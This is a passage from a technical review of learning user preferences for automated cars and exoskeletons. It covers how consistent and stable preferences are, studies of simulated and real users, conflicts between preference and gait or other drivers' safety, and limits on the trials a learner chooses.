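Much of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated users, most of whom answer according to the formula the learner assumes. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), for example, both the simulated people and the learner use the Bradley–Terry model, though the simulated people are much more consistent than the learner expects. Such tests show how quickly an algorithm learns if its assumptions are true, but they cannot reveal a feature missing from the formula, because the simulated users have no preferences outside it.

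Which method looks better can depend on the simulated user. In the driving simulations of Bıyık and colleagues, the weighted sum learned faster from users with linear rewards, while the Gaussian process did better with users whose rewards were quadratic. The simulations alone could not show which kind of user is more like a real passenger.

Simulated mistakes are also easier to correct than human ones because they are usually random and independent, so they tend to cancel out over many answers. But the participant in Bıyık and Sadigh's study who mistook some collisions for near misses was wrong in the same direction each time. More answers from that person would lead the algorithm to assign more probability to the wrong weights.

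A few studies have varied the simulated errors. Basu and colleagues made their simulated users better or worse at naming reasons than the learner's model assumed. With random reasons, the learner performed about as well as it did with comparisons alone, and at best it performed as well as it did with perfect users. Letting simulated users answer "I don't know" when asked for a reason improved learning. But when Basu and colleagues added this behaviour to the learner's model, so that it could avoid questions likely to get that answer, it learned much less. They had expected the more accurate user model to help, and suspect that this model interacts badly with volume removal.

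*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested two choice formulas on people's comparisons of clips from a simulated delivery task. One assumes, as most of the driving methods do, that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. The other assumes that they prefer the clip with less regret, meaning that its decisions are closer to the best possible. With large amounts of data, both formulas led to near-optimal behaviour, but the regret formula almost always did slightly better. With small amounts, the regret formula led to near-optimal behaviour more often.

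The difference matters when a short clip ends before the consequences of the driving are visible. Suppose one car keeps its speed but gets stuck behind a lorry, while another slows briefly to move into a clear lane. The first may have the higher total reward within the clip, but a viewer who thinks ahead would choose the second. A system using the total-reward formula would treat that choice as a mistake or as evidence that the viewer likes to drive slowly.

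As a practical compromise, Kadokawa and colleagues used their five participants' answers to decide how different two movements must be before a simulated user can tell them apart, then ran the large experiments with simulated users. Asking the same person some questions more than once would be another check. If the answers change, the person is guessing or the drives are too similar to tell apart. If someone keeps giving an answer that the formula predicts badly, random error is an unlikely explanation, and the designer should look for a missing feature or ask what the person saw.

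## Do preferences stay the same over time and across situations?

A passenger who answers a repeated question differently may have been guessing, or may now want something different. Most learning algorithms assume that preferences stay the same. They combine all the answers as evidence about one set of weights, so an answer from the first minute counts as much as one from the last. Mo and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, while many others leave it implicit in their formulas.

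### The weight of old answers

Suppose a learner is again deciding whether a passenger is the speed-lover or the smoothness-lover, and keeps asking about two trips that differ by (1, −1) in speed and smoothness. Each answer of "A", the faster trip, multiplies the odds that the passenger is the speed-lover by 1.82, so 20 of them raise the odds from even to about 163,000 to 1. If the passenger then loses the taste for speed and always answers "B", the learner needs another 20 answers to return to even odds. Real answers are more mixed, which keeps the odds lower, but unlearning a preference still takes, on average, as many answers as learning it did.

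Discounting speeds this up. Before adding each new answer, the learner shrinks the logarithm of the odds by a factor γ below one:

new log-odds = γ · (old log-odds) ± 0.6

The sign is plus for "A" and minus for "B". With γ = 0.9, the 20 "A" answers give odds of only about 195 to 1, and six later "B" answers cancel them.

Discounting makes the estimate less reliable for passengers whose preferences never change. Under the logistic formula, a true speed-lover answers "A" to this question only 65% of the time. Without discounting, the learner still becomes almost certain as answers accumulate. With γ = 0.9, old answers lose weight as fast as new ones add evidence, so the log-odds level off at about 1.75 on average, a probability of 85%. A chance run of "B" answers can then put the wrong hypothesis ahead, however long the passenger has used the car. A γ of 0.98 gives a much steadier estimate,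 but it takes 15 "B" answers to overturn the original 20.

Some systems discount older feedback, though their designers don't use the term. In Schwager and colleagues' speed controller, each new correction halves the influence of the earlier ones, and Talk2Drive gives priority to the passenger's latest comment.

*Time-Varying Preference Bandits for Robot Behavior Personalization* (2024) adds discounting to the usual weighted sum of features. The learner also discounts its record of past questions, so its uncertainty grows again for features that recent questions have not covered. A theorem bounds the total regret, but the average regret per round is guaranteed to shrink towards zero only if the number of preference changes grows more slowly than the square root of the number of rounds.

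In a driving simulation, the simulated user's weights changed abruptly after 100 and 200 rounds. The discounting learner adapted, while six learners that chose questions in other ways and did not discount adapted poorly. Part of its advantage probably came from its different rule for choosing questions, because it also learned faster than most of the others in a test where a simulated user's preferences never changed, which discounting cannot explain.

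Nine people then taught a real robot arm to carry an object past a laptop. Halfway through, the researchers added a fragile object, such as a wine glass, to prompt a change in preference. Participants judged that the arm's final movement matched their wishes better when the learner used discounting than when it did not. But they may have wanted the arm to keep clear of fragile objects all along, in which case only the situation had changed. If the researchers had then removed the fragile object, the learner would have had to relearn what it had just discounted.

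### Three causes of a changed answer

People may answer differently over time because the situation has changed, because they have adapted to the machine, or because they have changed their mind. Discounting older answers suits some of these cases better than others.

A passenger may like brisk driving on the weekday commute and gentle driving at weekends with children in the car. With γ = 0.9, 20 weekday answers reduce the weight of the previous weekend's answers to 12%, so the car must relearn the gentle style every Saturday. It would do better to keep both styles and record which situation each belongs to.

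Exoskeleton wearers mostly become more skilled with practice and do not quickly lose that skill. Because their early answers become less useful as they adapt, it makes sense to give those answers less weight, to let people practise before tuning the device, and to tune it again later.

People can change their minds within minutes, for no reason a sensor could detect, and change back just as quickly. Waiting for enough new answers is then too slow, so they need a direct way to tell the machine.

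When a person's preference seems to have changed, a designer could look for the cause by repeating an old comparison in its original situation. If the person gives the old answer again, the change of situation probably caused the difference. If an exoskeleton wearer now finds every setting more comfortable than before, practice is more likely the cause.

### Finding the same setting again by feel

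Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022), in *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, measured how consistently people choose and what changes their choices. Twelve newcomers and 12 people who knew about the technology, all without disabilities, walked with a powered exoskeleton on each ankle. They set the assistance on a touch screen that showed only a blank grid. One axis controlled the peak torque and the other its timing, but nobody told participants this, according to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings*. The researchers also rearranged the grid for every trial (Exoskeleton Report, *Letting Exoskeleton Users Choose Their Own Settings, Dynamic Walking 2020*, 2022), so participants could not return to a favourite setting by touching the same spot.

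They still found similar settings. Preferred peak torques ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres across the group, while each person's choices varied between trials by an average standard deviation of 1.7 newton-metres. Preferred timings ranged from 54.1% to 59.2% of a stride, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points within a person. The standard deviation within a person was about a seventh of the group's range for torque but nearly a third for timing, so torque distinguished people more clearly.

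With a standard deviation of 1.7 newton-metres, two choices by the same person typically differ by about 2 newton-metres. A learner should therefore treat a new choice 2 newton-metres above the last one as only weak evidence that the person's preference has changed.

Participants settled on a setting in 105 seconds on average. The University of Michigan reports the same time for first-time users. Newcomers were more consistent in the torque they chose at faster walking speeds.

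Newcomers came to prefer more torque as the experiment went on, and the knowledgeable group preferred more than the newcomers did. Nobody chose the maximum, so the device's limit probably did not restrict their choices. Neither height nor weight predicted the settings people preferred.

The difference between the groups is harder to explain than the newcomers' increase. The University of Michigan describes the knowledgeable participants as already experienced with exoskeletons, but Exoskeleton Report writes that the group included people who had only heard of them. If so, practice cannot explain the whole difference, and some people may have chosen a stronger push because they knew what the device was for. The newcomers' increase is better evidence that exposure changes preferences. It also matters for a search that starts from earlier wearers' choices, as Lee and colleagues' does, because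 the settings beginners prefer may be too weak for someone with more practice.

### Preferences that follow practice

Poggensee and Collins, in *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*, followed 15 people new to ankle exoskeletons through a test day and five days of training. On the test day, a standard assistance profile reduced their energy use by 10% compared with wearing the exoskeleton at zero torque. After training, the same profile reduced it by 28% in a group that had trained only with that profile, and by 31% in a group that had trained while an algorithm searched for energy-saving profiles. Because the profile was the same, the improvement came from the wearers.

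Most parameters settled before the wearers finished adapting, but the best peak torque kept rising slowly throughout the study. That fits the experiment by Ingraham and colleagues, in which newcomers came to prefer more torque, even though one study minimised energy use and the other asked people to choose. *Optimized hip-knee-ankle exoskeleton assistance reduces the metabolic cost of walking* also reports that experienced wearers can walk comfortably with more torque than beginners. Many of Poggensee and Collins's participants disliked the assistance at first and liked it more by the end, but the researchers did not measure preference directly.

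Practice can also mislead a learner that relies on ratings. In *The impact of gait pattern personalization*, participants found an exoskeleton's movements more comfortable, natural and smooth in the last trial than in the first, whichever gait they were given. Suppose practice makes each trial feel 0.1σ better than the previous one, where σ is the random error in a wearer's judgement. By trial 20, a gait would feel 1.9σ better than in trial 1, and a learner using ratings could wrongly attribute this improvement to the gait. Comparisons between successive trials are much less vulnerable, because a difference of 0.1σ hardly affects which of two gaits the wearer chooses.

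A learner can also take the passage of time into account. Kim, Chishty and Sergi, in *Using Dynamic Bayesian Optimization to Induce Desired Effects*, multiply the kernel of a Gaussian process by

(1 − α)^|t − t′|

where t and t′ are the times of two trials. If α is 0.05, two trials of the same setting have a correlation of 0.60 when they are ten trials apart and 0.13 when they are 40 apart. The model therefore relies more on recent results and becomes uncertain again about settings it has not tried for a while.

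In simulations of people who were still learning to move with a device, this method never did worse than the standard one, and it generally did better after enough trials. The advantage appeared sooner when people's responses changed faster. However, the simulations ran for 100 or 200 trials, while most exoskeleton preference sessions have 50 or fewer, which may be too few to distinguish learning from noise. The simulations also modeled measured responses, which may change differently from preferences.

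The choice of trials can affect how people adapt. Poggensee and Collins restarted the search from the same point every day for a third group, which gave that group the most variation. After training, the standard profile saved this group only 17.5%. An algorithm that keeps testing very different profiles may therefore delay the stable preference it is meant to find.

### Sharing answers between walking speeds

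If preferences depend on the situation, researchers can estimate them separately for each one, as Liu and colleagues did for three walking speeds. But every new speed then requires another session. The method in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, published in September 2026, reduces this work by using answers at one speed to help estimate preferences at similar speeds. It assumes that preferences vary smoothly with conditions such as walking speed or the weight of a load.

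A single Gaussian process covers both the assistance settings x and the conditions c, with the kernel

k = s² · k_x(x, x′) · k_c(c, c′)

Both k_x and k_c fall with distance in the same way as CoSpar's kernel. With the value used in the simulations, k_c is 0.61 for two conditions half the range apart and 0.14 for two at opposite ends. So if the speeds run from 1.0 to 1.5 m/s, an answer at 1.0 m/s has a considerable effect on the estimates at 1.25 m/s but little effect at 1.5 m/s. Wearers compare two profiles only under the same condition, so they never have to judge whether a push at a slow walk felt better than one at a fast walk.

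Of the nine healthy adults who provided the data, six used an ankle exoskeleton and six used an elbow exoskeleton, with three using both. The ankle group tried 101 profiles at each of three speeds. The elbow group lifted weights in 26 trials under each of five combinations of load and prior exercise. After each trial, participants rated the profile as acceptable, ambiguous or unacceptable and, from the second trial on, compared it with the previous one.

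Preferences tended to be more alike under similar conditions. As people walked faster, their preferred ankle settings shifted towards stronger and earlier pushes. The researchers also gave three learners only five successive trials per condition and checked how closely their estimates correlated with a model fitted to all of each person's answers.

| Learner | Ankle: correlation with full model | Elbow: correlation with full model |
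|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each condition | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| One model that ignores conditions | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Shared model that includes conditions | 0.72 | 0.53 |

To match the shared model, the separate models would have needed about eight trials per condition for the ankle and six for the elbow, so the shared model saved about 37% and 17% of the trials, respectively. Its advantage shrank with more data. With 20 trials per condition, it was slightly worse than the separate models for the elbow. However, 20 trials were most of the 26 used for the full elbow model, so the separate models were bound to come close to that model.

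The shared model did worse than separate models when simulated preferences were unrelated or only weakly related across conditions, because it applied answers from one condition to others where they did not hold. A system would need to check that a wearer's preferences vary smoothly across conditions before relying on the shared model.

The full model is itself an estimate, so agreement with it does not prove that a learner has found what the wearer prefers. The researchers also compared the learners on recorded data, so the wearers' answers never influenced which profile came next. They write that prospective human studies are still needed to test whether the method improves assistance or reduces the number of trials when it personalises a device during use.

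They also suspect that earlier trials affected later answers. Someone who felt a strong push at the wrong moment may become wary of strong pushes in general. They therefore suggest extending the model to account for recent experience and give older answers less weight.

### Moods in traffic

A speed or a load is easy to measure, but a driving situation may affect preferences through the passenger's mood. Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, give the example of a calm driver who becomes competitive after another car cuts in. They represent a person by several weight vectors, one for each mood, plus a rule for moving between moods. In the version they tested, the chance of being in mood m next depends on the features φ of the drive the person has just seen:

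P(m) = exp(β_m·φ) / Σ exp(β_j·φ)

The sum runs over all moods j, and the weights β_m determine which experiences lead to mood m. The learner estimates these weights along with the driving preferences in each mood.

Suppose a passenger has the speed-lover's weights when impatient and the smoothness-lover's when calm. Being cut off makes β·φ larger by 2 for the impatient mood than for the calm one, so the passenger becomes impatient with a probability of 88%. Given two drives that differ by (5, −5), the passenger then chooses the faster one 84% of the time. After a courteous encounter that favours the calm mood by the same amount, the passenger chooses it 16% of the time. If both kinds of encounter are equally common, the passenger chooses the faster drive half the time overall, and a learner with a single weight vector infers that the passenger is indifferent between the two drives.

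Ordinary comparisons between short clips hide changes in preference, so Basu and colleagues ask questions in stages. The person first watches a drive meant to set the mood. They then choose between two continuations of it, and then between two continuations of the one they chose. The answers can show how an event in one stage affects the choice in the next. The learner uses volume removal to select these staged questions from a database of 10,000.

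In driving simulations where users had two moods, the learner recovered the weights for both, even when the users made mistakes. It learned a mood faster if the user was in it more often, because more answers then carried information about it. The rule for changing moods took longest to learn. The runs with error-prone users lasted 2,000 staged questions, with two answers each, far more than any passenger would tolerate.

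The study with ten people found little sign of changing moods. The researchers started each participant from a general model learned from 50 staged questions. Participants rated drives based on their learned weights higher than drives based on altered or random weights. But the average rewards under a person's two sets of weights differed by only 6% to 12%, and ratings did not depend significantly on the mood the opening drive was meant to create.

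One explanation from Basu and colleagues is that legal driving allows only a small range of weights, so the questions mostly served to find that range. Another is that a simple simulator may not make anyone angry. The shared starting point may also have kept the two sets of weights similar. The simulations show that the method can find two moods when they exist, but the human study doesn't establish whether passengers' preferences change enough in traffic to justify so many questions.

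### When the person wants something else today

Letting wearers adjust the settings themselves may be the simplest way to handle changes in preference. *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (Newman, 2022) reports the view of Ingraham's team that nobody can predict every situation a wearer will meet, and that direct control lets the wearer supply the missing information at the time. This is practical with two parameters and a setting found in under two minutes, but the wearer would need help with six parameters.

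Janwani, Lerner and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton*, find a set of good compromises between goals in advance. They give the example of someone who usually wants to save energy while walking but is late for a meeting and wants speed. The learner can then switch to another compromise, without starting again as it would if it had fixed the balance between the two goals.

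The exoskeleton experiment had two goals, low energy use and comfort, and used a separate Gaussian process for each. The method discards a setting if another is better on one goal and at least as good on the other. Suppose setting A saves 12% of the wearer's energy and gets a comfort rating of 2, B saves 8% and gets 4, and C saves 7% and gets 3. The method discards C because B is better on both goals. It keeps both A and B because which is better depends on what the wearer wants that day. To find settings for different priorities, the algorithm draws a new random balance between the goals each time it chooses a trial.

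The researchers tuned three parameters in this way. In later validation trials, the ranking of the selected settings on a single goal largely matched the model's predictions for each wearer. The method can adapt when a wearer's priorities shift among the goals it has measured, but it would not help someone who starts to care about an unmeasured one, such as motor noise. It also assumes that a setting's comfort and energy use stay the same, but both can change as the wearer gains practice.

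## Is the preferred setting also the one that serves the user and others?

A passenger may enjoy a lane change that makes another driver brake, and a patient may feel most comfortable with an exoskeleton setting that worsens their gait. An algorithm that optimizes only for the person's preferences would count both as successes.

### The way people drive and the way they want to be driven

Designers who train a car on its owner's driving assume that people want to be driven the way they drive. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang et al., 2018) tested this assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile route with 14 tasks, such as merging onto an expressway. They later returned as passengers and experienced four driving styles on some of the same tasks: their own recorded driving, another participant's, and two styles the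 researchers had recorded, one clearly aggressive and one clearly defensive.

The researchers did not tell participants that they would see their own driving. In pilot runs, some people had recognised their driving from quirks such as braking too early with a stiff pedal. The researchers therefore adjusted the controls, changed the scenery, reordered the tasks and smoothed the car's sideways movements.

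They compared styles using a defensiveness score, which averaged features such as the distance to the car ahead, the braking distance before a junction and the speed in turns. Overall, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Nine of the 15 participants preferred a different style from their own in at least one of the four test tasks.

Most participants believed they were choosing their own driving style. In each task, 80 to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46 to 67% failed to identify which one was. The defensiveness of the preferred style correlated at 0.86 with that of the style participants thought was their own, which correlated at only 0.40 with the defensiveness of their actual style.

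Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car that drives the way they think they drive. But in the same interview, participants rated both how much they liked each drive and how similar it was to their own driving, so liking a drive may also have made them more likely to rate it as similar.

The study gives better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size. In the two tasks with a significant effect, the defensive car kept much larger gaps during lane changes than nearly all the participants did. A participant who wanted slightly more room than they leave when driving may have had to choose a car that left far more. The simulator also did not move, so participants could not feel the car brake or turn.

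### Why recordings of a driver mislead

Random slips in a person's driving tend to cancel out over many recordings, but a consistent difference between how they drive and how they want to be driven does not. Suppose someone drives 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead but would prefer a two-second gap as a passenger. After ten recordings, a system that learns from their driving will estimate a preference near 1.5 seconds, and after 100 the estimate will be more precise but still near 1.5.

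Asking the owner whether the car drives like them would not reveal the error. Many participants took a more defensive style to be their own, so an owner might say that a car with a different style drives like them, or fail to recognize an exact copy. One participant, watching a recording of their own drive, complained that the car left more room than they would have.

The difference between people's own and preferred driving styles depended significantly on the task, so a designer could not reliably correct the recordings by making every car somewhat more defensive than its owner. In the task where a slowing car ahead forced a lane change, several participants had driven more defensively than even the defensive car. They preferred that car to their own style, so the correction would have made their ride worse.

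Basu and colleagues suggest learning how each person's preferred style differs from the way they drive, and supplementing demonstrations with other kinds of feedback. Comparisons are suitable because people judge the ride as passengers. Takeovers are less clearly suitable because the person becomes the driver again when making the correction.

### The driver in the other car

If passengers want a gentler ride than they would give themselves, cars that follow their preferences could also be safer for other people. But this preference is an average, and some passengers want a less gentle ride than their own driving. Basu (2019), in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, describes a lane change with a car approaching from behind in the target lane. The automated car would learn to wait and merge behind the other car for a passenger who cares most about safety, but to merge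 in front for one who values speed.

Suppose the passenger's car travels at 25 m/s, the car approaching from behind travels at 30 m/s, and the other driver takes one second to react. If the passenger's car pulls in 20 metres ahead, 15 metres remain when the other driver starts to brake, and a deceleration of 0.83 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision. If it pulls in ten metres ahead, only five metres remain, and the other driver has to brake three times as hard, at 2.5 m/s². The passenger's car can move the same way in both cases, so features such as its speed and acceleration would not distinguish them. The weight on distance would reflect only how much the passenger minds the short gap.

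The word "defensive" may describe a driving style from the passenger's perspective. Only one feature in Basu and colleagues' experiment measured the room left for a car behind, and it applied when the participant's car returned to its lane. On that feature, the "defensive" car was more aggressive than the "aggressive" one, and several participants preferred the "defensive" style in that task.

Passengers can accept a risk to themselves in return for a faster trip, but other road users haven't agreed to that risk and don't benefit from the time saved. This is a strong reason not to base the weight on safety on one passenger's answers, especially as two of Bıyık and Sadigh's ten participants tolerated some collisions. Even the fixed weight on collision risk that Mo and colleagues use does not prevent a lane change that only forces someone else to brake.

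Most aspects of driving affect both the passenger and other road users, so it is hard to let passengers choose only what affects themselves and fix everything else. Hard braking is uncomfortable for the passenger and dangerous for the car behind, while a cautious car can hold up traffic. Lim and colleagues' simulated car, for example, drove more slowly in dense traffic because it kept its user's preferred gaps. Asking people in the other cars would help show which of these effects they mind, but the other vehicles in these driving experiments were simulated.

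### A preferred setting can worsen the walk

With an assistive device, the person who chooses the setting also bears most of the consequences. Choe and colleagues measured those consequences in nine people with weakness on one side after a stroke a median of nine years earlier. The participants used a neuroprosthesis, which electrically stimulated the calf muscle to push the foot down during each step and the shin muscle to lift the toes.

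The researchers varied the strength and start time of the calf stimulation, which gave 25 settings. They kept the shin stimulation fixed so that the toes would clear the ground safely. Participants walked on a treadmill, alternating 30 seconds with stimulation and 30 seconds without. After each new setting, they said which of the last two felt safer, which was more comfortable and which assisted them more. Cameras and force plates recorded their movements.

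Another 36 clinicians watched side-by-side videos of the patients using successive settings and answered the same questions. The researchers fitted Gaussian processes to the answers and to 20 measures of gait, such as the forward push from the weak leg. The models let them find the setting that maximised one outcome and estimate its effect on the others.

The table shows median results for three of the gait measures. Changes in gait are relative to walking without stimulation. On the preference scale, 0 is the average across settings and 1 is the person's favourite.

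| Gait measure | Change at the best setting for this measure | Change at patients' favourite | Change at clinicians' favourite | Patients' preference for the measure's best setting | Clinicians' preference for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward push, in newton-seconds per kg | +0.068 | −0.030 | 0.000 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Angle of the foot at landing | 7.6° better | 1.8° worse | 3.4° worse | −0.18 | −0.21 |
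| Time on the ground relative to time in the air | +0.201 | +0.031 | +0.057 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Some difference between the first and second columns of results was inevitable, because a setting chosen to maximise forward push must do at least as well on modelled push as any other setting. The more important result is that the patients' typical favourite produced less push than walking without stimulation. The best settings for gait also scored below average on preference, so a randomly chosen setting would have pleased people slightly more.

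These results come from models fitted to 25 settings per person, and the outcomes varied widely between patients. Each patient compared each pair only once, after a short walk. They also never compared stimulation with no stimulation, so the study does not show whether they would have preferred even their favourite setting to none.

Part of the conflict may be specific to electrical stimulation, which can be painful. The strongest settings were at the limit of what each patient could tolerate, so a setting that made the foot push harder may also have hurt more. An exoskeleton pushes the limb from outside. If stronger assistance does not hurt, preference and gait may conflict less.

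### The case for following preference

Even a large improvement in gait does not help someone who stops wearing the device. Choe and colleagues cite low prescription rates and high abandonment rates for wearable devices, and argue that satisfying patients and clinicians would make abandonment less likely. In *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness*, Clites, Shepherd and colleagues (2021) argue more broadly for using preference as a measure of success. Comfort, stability and muscle fatigue matter to wearers and are hard to measure, but wearers can feel all of them at once. Asking wearers what they prefer also requires no breathing mask or motion-capture laboratory.

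A second argument is that people barely notice the metabolic benefit that most exoskeleton researchers try to maximise. In *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?* (Medrano, Thomas and Rouse, 2022), ten people walked with powered ankle exoskeletons while the assistance changed every two minutes. After each change, they said whether they were exerting themselves more than before. Their metabolic rate had to change by 22.7% on average before they answered correctly 75% of the time.

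Exoskeletons had reduced metabolic rate by an average of only 9.6% in the preceding decade. An average wearer would notice a change of that size 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Individual thresholds ranged from 6.4% to 69.9%, and three of the ten people could probably have noticed a typical reduction. By contrast, people with below-knee amputations could detect a 7.7% change in the stiffness of a prosthetic ankle, according to *Amputee perception of prosthetic ankle stiffness during locomotion*.

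Medrano, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *The economic value of augmentative exoskeletons and their assistance*, asked wearers to put a price on the whole experience. Participants bid the payment they would need to walk uphill for another two minutes. The lowest bidder walked and received the second-lowest bid, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. If the bids were 50 cents, 75 cents and a dollar, the lowest bidder would walk for 75 cents.

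In ten people, the assistance alone was worth 33.8% of the price they demanded for walking without the exoskeleton, but wearing the device unpowered had a negative value of 31.8%. Across all 16 participants, the powered exoskeleton had an average net value of 5.8%, not significantly different from zero. An engineer who measured only the benefit of the assistance would miss the burden of the device's weight and discomfort.

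### When an unnoticed benefit still counts

People can benefit from a change they do not notice. Medrano and colleagues acknowledge that an energy saving may become easier to feel over a longer walk than their two-minute trials. They also cite experiments in which people adjusted their gait to save as little as about 5% of their energy, possibly without being aware of it. A learner that relies on people's answers cannot use a response they are unaware of.

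The link between preference and willingness to wear a device also needs direct evidence. Medrano and colleagues cite research on software and other technologies, in which people who found a product useful were more likely to intend to use it. This makes the link plausible for exoskeletons, but a better test would be to give people either their preferred setting or the one with the greatest measured benefit and record how long each group kept wearing the device.

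People sometimes prefer settings that also bring a measured benefit. In a study by Schäfer and colleagues, wearers saved energy with hip assistance they had tuned by feel. In an experiment by Clites and colleagues, seven people with below-knee amputations used an unmarked dial to choose the stiffness of a prosthetic ankle. The prosthetic and unaffected joints moved most alike at the preferred stiffness, which may be a clinical benefit, but preferred stiffness was not significantly related to metabolic rate. The researchers write that nobody yet knows whether people prefer settings that are good for them in the long term.

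How much weight preference deserves depends on what the device is for. Medrano and colleagues favour measuring success by the wearer's own valuation, but they grant in their auction study that rehabilitation devices have a clear physiological goal, restoring an impaired gait. Devices for able-bodied people have no such agreed goal. If a healthy hiker prefers a comfortable push to one that saves more energy, there is little reason to overrule them. But a stroke patient's comfortable setting could slow their recovery, so a clinician has grounds to object.

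### What patients feel and clinicians see

Clinicians can object to a user's preferred setting because of their training, but they also judge from different information than the user does. In *Comparing preference of ankle–foot stiffness in below-knee amputees and prosthetists* (Shepherd and Rouse, 2020), seven people walked on a prosthetic foot with adjustable stiffness while prosthetists watched. After each walk, the wearer and the prosthetists silently indicated whether they wanted the foot stiffer or softer.

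On average, the prosthetists preferred a foot 26% stiffer than the wearers did, and they were much less consistent. The measured consistency implies that if a foot were 10% stiffer than a person preferred, a typical wearer would ask for a softer one about 96% of the time, and a typical prosthetist about 67% of the time. The wearers' consistency doesn't show that they were right, because someone can reliably choose a foot that harms them. Shepherd and Rouse had no independent measure of the best stiffness.

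When the wearer and a prosthetist then chose together, neither's preference consistently prevailed. One wearer had chosen very consistently alone but moved towards the prosthetist's choice, later explaining that the prosthetist might know what was best in the long term. In another pair, the prosthetist let the wearer suggest most of the changes because the changes were too small to see. A learner that recorded only the final choice could not determine whether it reflected comfort, expert advice or deference.

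Choe and colleagues looked for the aspects of gait behind each group's preferences. They broke the recorded movements and forces into 96 typical patterns per patient, then added patterns one at a time to a weighted sum that approximated that patient's preferences. Three or four patterns were enough for the sum to correlate with the preferences above 0.8.

Pelvis movements mattered significantly more than expected by chance when clinicians judged safety, comfort and assistance. Visible movements also mattered more than forces in their safety judgements, as one would expect from people watching a video. Clinicians' three kinds of judgement were closely related, while patients' may have depended on different parts of the body. The ankle seemed relatively important when patients judged assistance, and the knee when they judged safety, but these differences were not statistically significant.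 It took more patterns to approximate clinicians' safety preferences than patients'.

No single type of movement or force explained most people's preferences. The approximations are weaker evidence of causes than the correlations suggest. Both preference and gait varied smoothly with the same two settings, so a few patterns chosen from 96 could match someone's preferences even if the person was responding to something else, such as pain. The researchers would need to change one aspect of gait while holding the others steady to find out what patients notice.

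### Preference within limits

Choe and colleagues' remedy starts with the patient's preference and subtracts a penalty wherever chosen gait measures become worse than in walking without stimulation. For a setting a, the score is

score(a) = P(a) + α · Σ (|w_j| / σ_j) · min(M_j(a), 0)

P is the modelled preference, and M_j is the modelled change in gait measure j, positive if the measure improves. w_j is how much measure j contributes to the approximation of the patient's preferences, σ_j is the measure's normal variation without stimulation, and α sets how severe the penalties are. Improvements do not raise the score, so the method looks for the setting the patient likes best among those that do no measured harm.

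With a low α, a strong enough preference can outweigh the harm a setting does. Suppose setting A has a preference of 1.0 but worsens a measure by half its normal variation, while setting B has a preference of 0.7 and worsens nothing. The measure has a weight of 0.6. If α is 0.5, A scores 0.85 to B's 0.7, and the method chooses A. If α is 3.2, A scores only 0.04, and the method chooses B.

At an α of about 3.2, the method chose settings with much higher modelled preference than those chosen purely for gait. With one gait measure, the median rose from −0.40 to 1.00, the highest possible value, so at least half of these patients gave up none of their modelled preference. With ten measures, it rose from −0.12 to 0.55. More measures left fewer acceptable settings because improving one measure often worsened another.

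For one patient, the balanced setting improved three measures by 6.8 to 11.4% in the model, while the patient's preferred setting worsened them by 4.5 to 15.8%. These figures are calculations from recorded data, and nobody walked with the balanced settings to check the predictions. The researchers tested the method only on this neuroprosthesis, not on an exoskeleton. A clinic would also need a cheaper way to measure gait than motion capture and force plates.

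The method protects the measures that best reproduce the patient's preferences, which may not be the ones that matter most for recovery. If a patient's preferences depended little on forward push, a setting could reduce it without penalty. A clinician could instead select the measures to protect in advance and use the patient's answers only to choose among settings that preserve them.

The same formula could apply to driving, with M_j measuring how hard the car makes others brake or how long it delays them. Choosing a baseline would be harder than for an exoskeleton, where the patient's unassisted walk is a natural one. Almost every lane change in dense traffic affects someone, so regulators or the public would have to decide how much one passenger may impose on other drivers.

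## What keeps the trials that a learner chooses from causing harm?

A car or exoskeleton that learns a person's preferences must sometimes try settings on that person before it can predict their effects. Researchers protect the person by limiting the available settings, steering the search away from settings the person will probably dislike, imposing rules that the person's answers cannot change, and having a program or a human ready to step in.

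### Drawing the limits in advance

Most exoskeleton learners can choose only among settings that engineers have approved. CoSpar takes its gaits from a library of stable walks, and Schäfer and colleagues kept the peak push of their hip exoskeleton the same for everyone. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* searches only among "admissible" settings.

These limits work from the first trial, when the learner knows nothing about the wearer. But they rely on engineers to foresee what could go wrong. Separate limits on each parameter are especially easy to get wrong. For example, the limits might let a push start between 10% and 30% of the stride and peak between 25% and 45%. A push that starts at 24% and peaks at 25% stays within both limits, but reaches full force in about a hundredth of a second. A library of gaits avoids this problem if engineers check each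 gait as a whole.

Limits can also exclude the setting a person would like best. In the six-setting experiment on Atalante, one wearer's favourite step was 17.7 cm, close to the longest available, so that wearer might have liked a longer one. If many favourites lie near a limit, engineers have reason to check whether they can safely extend it.

### Learning which gaits to avoid

*ROIAL*, published in 2021, addresses the problem that a gait on the Atalante exoskeleton can be stable and still feel dangerous to the wearer. Mapping a wearer's preferences across the whole range of gaits requires trials far from the favourite, and some of these may feel unsafe. The method is therefore designed to identify a "region of avoidance" and map only the remaining gaits, the "region of interest".

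Comparisons alone cannot locate the boundary, because a wearer may prefer one gait to another even when both feel unsafe. The wearer therefore also gives each gait one of four labels. "Very bad" means that the gait feels unsafe, or so uncomfortable that the wearer never wants to repeat it. "Bad" means that the wearer dislikes the gait but does not feel unsafe. "Neutral" means that the wearer would try it again, and "good" means that they would happily continue for a long time. The very bad gaits make up the region of avoidance.

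ROIAL models the value f of each gait with a Gaussian process and separates the labels with three thresholds, b₁, b₂ and b₃. The probability of label j is

P(label j) = g((b_j − f) / c) − g((b_{j−1} − f) / c)

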